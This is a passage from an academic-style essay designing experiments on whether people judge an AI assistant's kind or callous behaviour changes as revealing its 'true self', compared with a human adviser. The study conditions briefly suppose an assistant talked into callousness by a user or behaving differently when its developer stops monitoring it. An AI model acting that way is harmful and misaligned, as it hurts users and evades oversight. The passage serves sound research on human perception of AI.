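However, reading that an assistant used to be kind is different from having known it for months. A field experiment could give people an assistant for planning meals and trips. Half would use a considerate version for a month and half a curt one, then the groups would swap. Afterwards, everyone would say which version was the real one. Suppose 80% of those who met the considerate version first choose it, and 40% of those who met it second do. The average is 60%, so being considerate adds 10 percentage points to an even split.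 Meeting that version first adds another 20 points, and meeting it second subtracts 20. Letting some participants decide when to switch would also test Ru's suggestion that users accept changes they have chosen.

People may also imagine different causes for good and bad changes. If a story doesn't explain the change, they might assume that engineers made an assistant kinder but that a mischievous user made it callous. The bias score would then partly reflect these assumed causes. The basic vignettes prevent this by giving the same cause, a month of training, for changes in both directions.

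A follow-up study could vary what causes the change in behaviour. The AI might change through fine-tuning, through a user who talks it into behaving differently, or through its own reasoning about how to treat people. The human adviser would change through an employer's training, a persuasive friend, or private reflection. People who see AI virtue as a facade should find callousness most revealing when a user has talked the AI into it, because they think the user exposed what the facade was hiding. People who think the AI is good deep down should find kindness most revealing when the AI reasoned its way there. Comparing all three causes with 420 people per cell would take about 5,000 participants, even if the study left out neutral changes. The reasoning version also describes the AI as having more of a mind, and wording of that kind has reversed results about praise and blame before.

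The study should also vary whether the operator profits from the change. Some participants would read that a company changed the assistant because it expected to earn more. This is plausible whether the assistant became more patient or more curt, since patience keeps customers and curtness shortens conversations that cost money to run. Other participants would read that a charity runs the service and earns nothing from it. If the bias score is negative only for the company's assistant, the cause is probably distrust of the company.

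The AI and human versions of each story also have to seem equally good or equally bad. Lee and Feldman's participants rated each change from −100 (very bad) to 100 (very good), and the same scale would work here. If people rate a callous human adviser at −75 but a callous AI assistant at −40, a smaller bias for the AI could just mean they disapprove less of its callousness.

Researchers need to match these ratings, but that isn't enough. Participants rated the alcoholic's relapse the mildest of the eight bad changes (−51.2), yet the alcoholic's story produced the largest bias. They rated the boss's improvement at 76.0 and decline at −73.9, and the boss's story produced the smallest bias. So researchers shouldn't compare an AI in one kind of story with a human in another, even if people find both changes equally good or bad. Where participants disagree about whether a change is an improvement,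 the analysis should use each person's own rating.

The result could also depend on how human-like the AI seems. People attribute different mental capacities to a language model when it is presented as a companion, so the basic vignettes should describe the AI plainly, without a human name or an emotional voice. Questions about the assistant's mind should come after the true-self rating, because asking them first may prompt people to think about feelings they would otherwise have ignored. A later study could use Pauketat and colleagues' descriptions of an assistant that directs itself, feels, does both or does neither. Another could compare real systems from *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* that differ in how much mind people see in them, although those systems also do different things.

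A more considerate assistant may also look more capable. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* raises the question of whether people expect artificial agents to become more moral as they become more intelligent. If they do, some may see the kinder assistant as an upgrade and rate it as they would a faster one. The story can state that the assistant's answers were equally accurate before and after the change.

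Another difference is that the adviser is one person, while the assistant may be a product with millions of users. Ru argues that questions of identity matter to users only once they see an AI as a particular individual rather than as one example of a type. Some participants could read about an assistant that a single family has used for years, and others about the same model as a mass-market service. If the bias appears only for the family's assistant, it is missing for the service because people don't think of a product as having a true self, not because the service is an AI.

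The hardest problem is wording the question. Asking whether an assistant is "true to the deepest aspects of its being" suggests that it has such aspects, and participants may go along with this to be cooperative. Without the phrase, though, the results couldn't be compared with the human data. The best compromise is to keep it for half the participants and ask the others how far the assistant's behaviour shows "what it is really like", with an option to say that there is nothing it is really like. Both groups should rate both humans and AIs. If people often choose that option for AIs, politeness probably influenced the AI ratings on the original question.

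### Whether "the same" means similar

Some researchers might prefer to ask whether a changed AI is still the same one, since earlier studies asked this about bands, nations and companion apps. Starmans and Bloom object in *Nothing Personal* (2018) that such research confuses identity with similarity. A kind man who turns cruel is still the same man, with the same passport and debts.

De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, replied by reversing the story. If Bob starts out cruel and becomes kind, he changes just as much, yet people are more willing to say that he is still the same person, which similarity alone can't explain. They also report that belief in a good essence accounted for judgements of identity in their data, whereas judgements of similarity did not.

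In their reply, *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?*, Starmans and Bloom accepted the asymmetry and agreed that belief in a good true self explains it. They deny only that the man who turns evil stops existing. Their objection doesn't apply to true-self ratings, which is a good reason to make those ratings the main measure for AI.

Another reply is to test whether judging someone to be the same person has consequences that judging them merely similar would not. In *The moral self and moral duties*, Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) asked 290 Americans to imagine that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of someone they loved and a stranger. In one version nothing else changed, and in the others both patients also lost either all their memories or their moral conscience. Participants said which patient was their loved one, and which they would save if there were medicine for only one.

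| Answered "neither patient" (first study) | No other change | Lost memories | Lost conscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient is your loved one? | 18% | 32% | 40% |
| Which patient should live? | 7% | 5% | 23% |

If people thought a loved one without a conscience was just a less similar version of the same person, they should have felt as much duty to save that person. More of them refused, which supports the reply. But the patients without a conscience also felt nothing when the scientist threatened to torture their families, so some participants may have thought it dangerous or pointless to save either of them.

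The second study weakens the reply further. Another 288 people decided which patient to take home and care for. This time, losing a conscience had no reliable effect on judgements of identity, and it reduced the sense of duty about as much as losing memories did. Everett and colleagues had registered this study in advance and could not explain why the earlier result did not recur.

Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, in *One—But Not the Same*, separated the two meanings more simply, by asking participants to count the people in a story. The 268 participants read about Phineas, a railway worker whose brain injury turns him from kind to cruel or from cruel to kind. On a seven-point scale, they agreed more that he had become a different person when he turned cruel (3.32) than when he turned kind (2.65). They also said how many people the story described, leaving out some minor characters. Of those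 who read that he turned cruel, 92.0% answered one, as did 93.1% of those who read that he turned kind. The asymmetry in the ratings therefore disappeared when people counted, which strongly supports Starmans and Bloom's view of what such ratings measure.

Researchers could also ask people to count AI systems, and the answers might vary more than they do for humans. One story could describe fine-tuning and another the replacement of one model with another, with exactly the same change in behaviour in both. Each story would end with the question "How many AI systems are in this story?" When GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, the correct answer is "two". If participants also answered "two" when fine-tuning made an assistant callous, but "one" when it made it kind, that would be a difference Schwenkler and colleagues did not find in judgements about people.

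Researchers could also run the AI study in Lithuanian, which has one phrase for being the same individual (*tas pats*) and another for being the same in character (*toks pats*). They could then ask about each separately without having to explain the difference. Everett and colleagues describe an experiment that used both phrases to study memory loss.

### Which questions to ask

The experiment should use several measures because no single one covers everything. The true-self rating should come first so that other questions can't influence it. For each belief about an AI, the table shows the expected answers on the other measures.

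| Measure | The AI is good deep down | Its virtue is a facade | Nothing lies behind its conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, with "none of these" | "True self" mainly for good changes | "True self" mainly for bad changes | Mostly "none of these" |
| Separate ratings of good and bad deep down | High good, low bad | Low good, high bad | Both low |
| What caused the change | Training released kindness, or added callousness | Training released callousness, or added kindness | Training added both |
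| How it acts when nobody is watching | Kindly | Callously | As its training dictates |
| Bets on its behaviour | On kindness | On callousness | On whatever training came last |

The forced-choice question is the best way to find people who think the AI has no true self. Lee and Feldman's version included a "none of the above" option with a box for comments, and those comments could be very informative when the question is about an AI. Since everything an AI does is learned, the question should describe the surface self as "how it comes across to people", replacing "it" with "he or she" when asking about a human.

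The forced choice is also less sensitive than the rating. People chose the true self for 68% of good changes and about 54% of bad ones. A study would need nearly 1,900 people per cell to have 90% power to detect a halving of that gap, more than four times as many as it would need with the rating.

People should rate how good and how bad the AI is deep down on two separate scales. On a single scale from bad to good, people who see neither in an AI would choose the middle, and so would people who see a mixture of both. Lee and Feldman's two average ratings for other people add up to 99 out of 100, as if more of one meant less of the other. Averages of 15 and 15 for an AI would be a clear sign that people see little of either in it. These ratings can't replace the vignettes, though, because such general beliefs poorly predicted people's answers about humans.

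A question about causes comes closer to what people mean when they say a mask slipped. Participants could divide 100 points between "the training brought out something that was already there" and "the training put something new there". Lee and Feldman asked a similar question about their political stories. The question's weakness for AI is that the answer is partly technical. Someone who has read about emergent misalignment may give most points to "already there" because they know about pretraining, whatever they think about true selves.

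Participants could estimate how often the patient assistant would insult a user if its developer stopped monitoring it. Such predictions are easy to understand, but they are mainly judgements of character, so a study that used only predictions could easily mistake distrust for inversion.

Researchers could fine-tune an open-weight model to be patient or callous, then train it further on unrelated material such as recipes. They could ask participants which version is the real one, and pay a bonus for correctly predicting how the model treats users after the further training, because money makes people think harder before answering. Someone who says the callous version is the real one but predicts patience may not have meant the first answer. However, the prediction still measures what people expect the AI to do, which may differ from what they consider its true self.

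Another study, closer to the body-switch studies, could give participants a small bonus and let them give up part of it to stop a laboratory from deleting either the patient version or the callous one. This would show which version they care about, but most people would rather save a kind assistant than a callous one, even if they thought its kindness was fake. The payments would therefore help check whether participants are sincere, but researchers would still need to ask them about the true self.

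### Bias or reasonable inference

If people judge an AI more harshly than a person, they may be biased, or they may have different evidence about the two. They have met thousands of people and read alarming stories about chatbots. To separate these explanations, researchers have to give participants the same evidence about the AI and the person.

*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* is a precedent for such studies. Participants watched a human and an artificial agent that were equally accurate, because the performance of both was taken from earlier participants. They rated the artificial agent 0.70 standard deviations more competent and 0.33 more trustworthy. The difference may have come from what they already believed about machines, since it can't have come from what they saw. Those beliefs could be quite reasonable, because many machines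 are more accurate than people.

A stricter test would also tell participants how common each kind of agent is. Suppose an advice service has tested ten assistants. Five are considerate and answer kindly in eight out of ten private conversations. The other five are callous and answer kindly in two out of ten. Participants see one conversation with an assistant chosen at random. If the answer is kind, the chance that the assistant is considerate is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%, which is also the chance that the assistant is callous if the answer is callous. Other participants get the same numbers about ten human advisers.

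With these numbers, good and bad conduct are equally informative, so any difference in how people weigh them needs another explanation. Suppose people answer 80% in both cases for the human, but for the AI they answer 65% after a kind reply and 90% after a callous one. They would be giving the AI too little credit and too much blame for equally strong evidence. If they instead answer 80% in all four cases, their suspicion of AI in everyday life probably comes from what they have heard about it.

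Some participants won't believe the numbers, particularly if they think a company would hide its callous assistants. Before showing the conversation, researchers should ask participants how many of the ten assistants they think are really considerate, and how often each kind would answer kindly. Researchers can then calculate what each person ought to conclude from their own beliefs. Someone who thinks eight of the ten are callous is pessimistic, but they are weighing the evidence fairly if their answer follows from that belief.

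This calculation has a correct answer because it concerns how an assistant tends to behave, but a true-self rating has none if Strohminger and colleagues are right that the true self is a fiction. Researchers should therefore ask the true-self question after the calculation. If people estimate the same 80% chance that an adviser and an assistant are considerate, but say that kindness is truer to the adviser, that difference might be a prejudice against machines, or a considered view that only something with feelings can have a kind true self. To find out which, researchers could ask the same people about an assistant they believe can feel.
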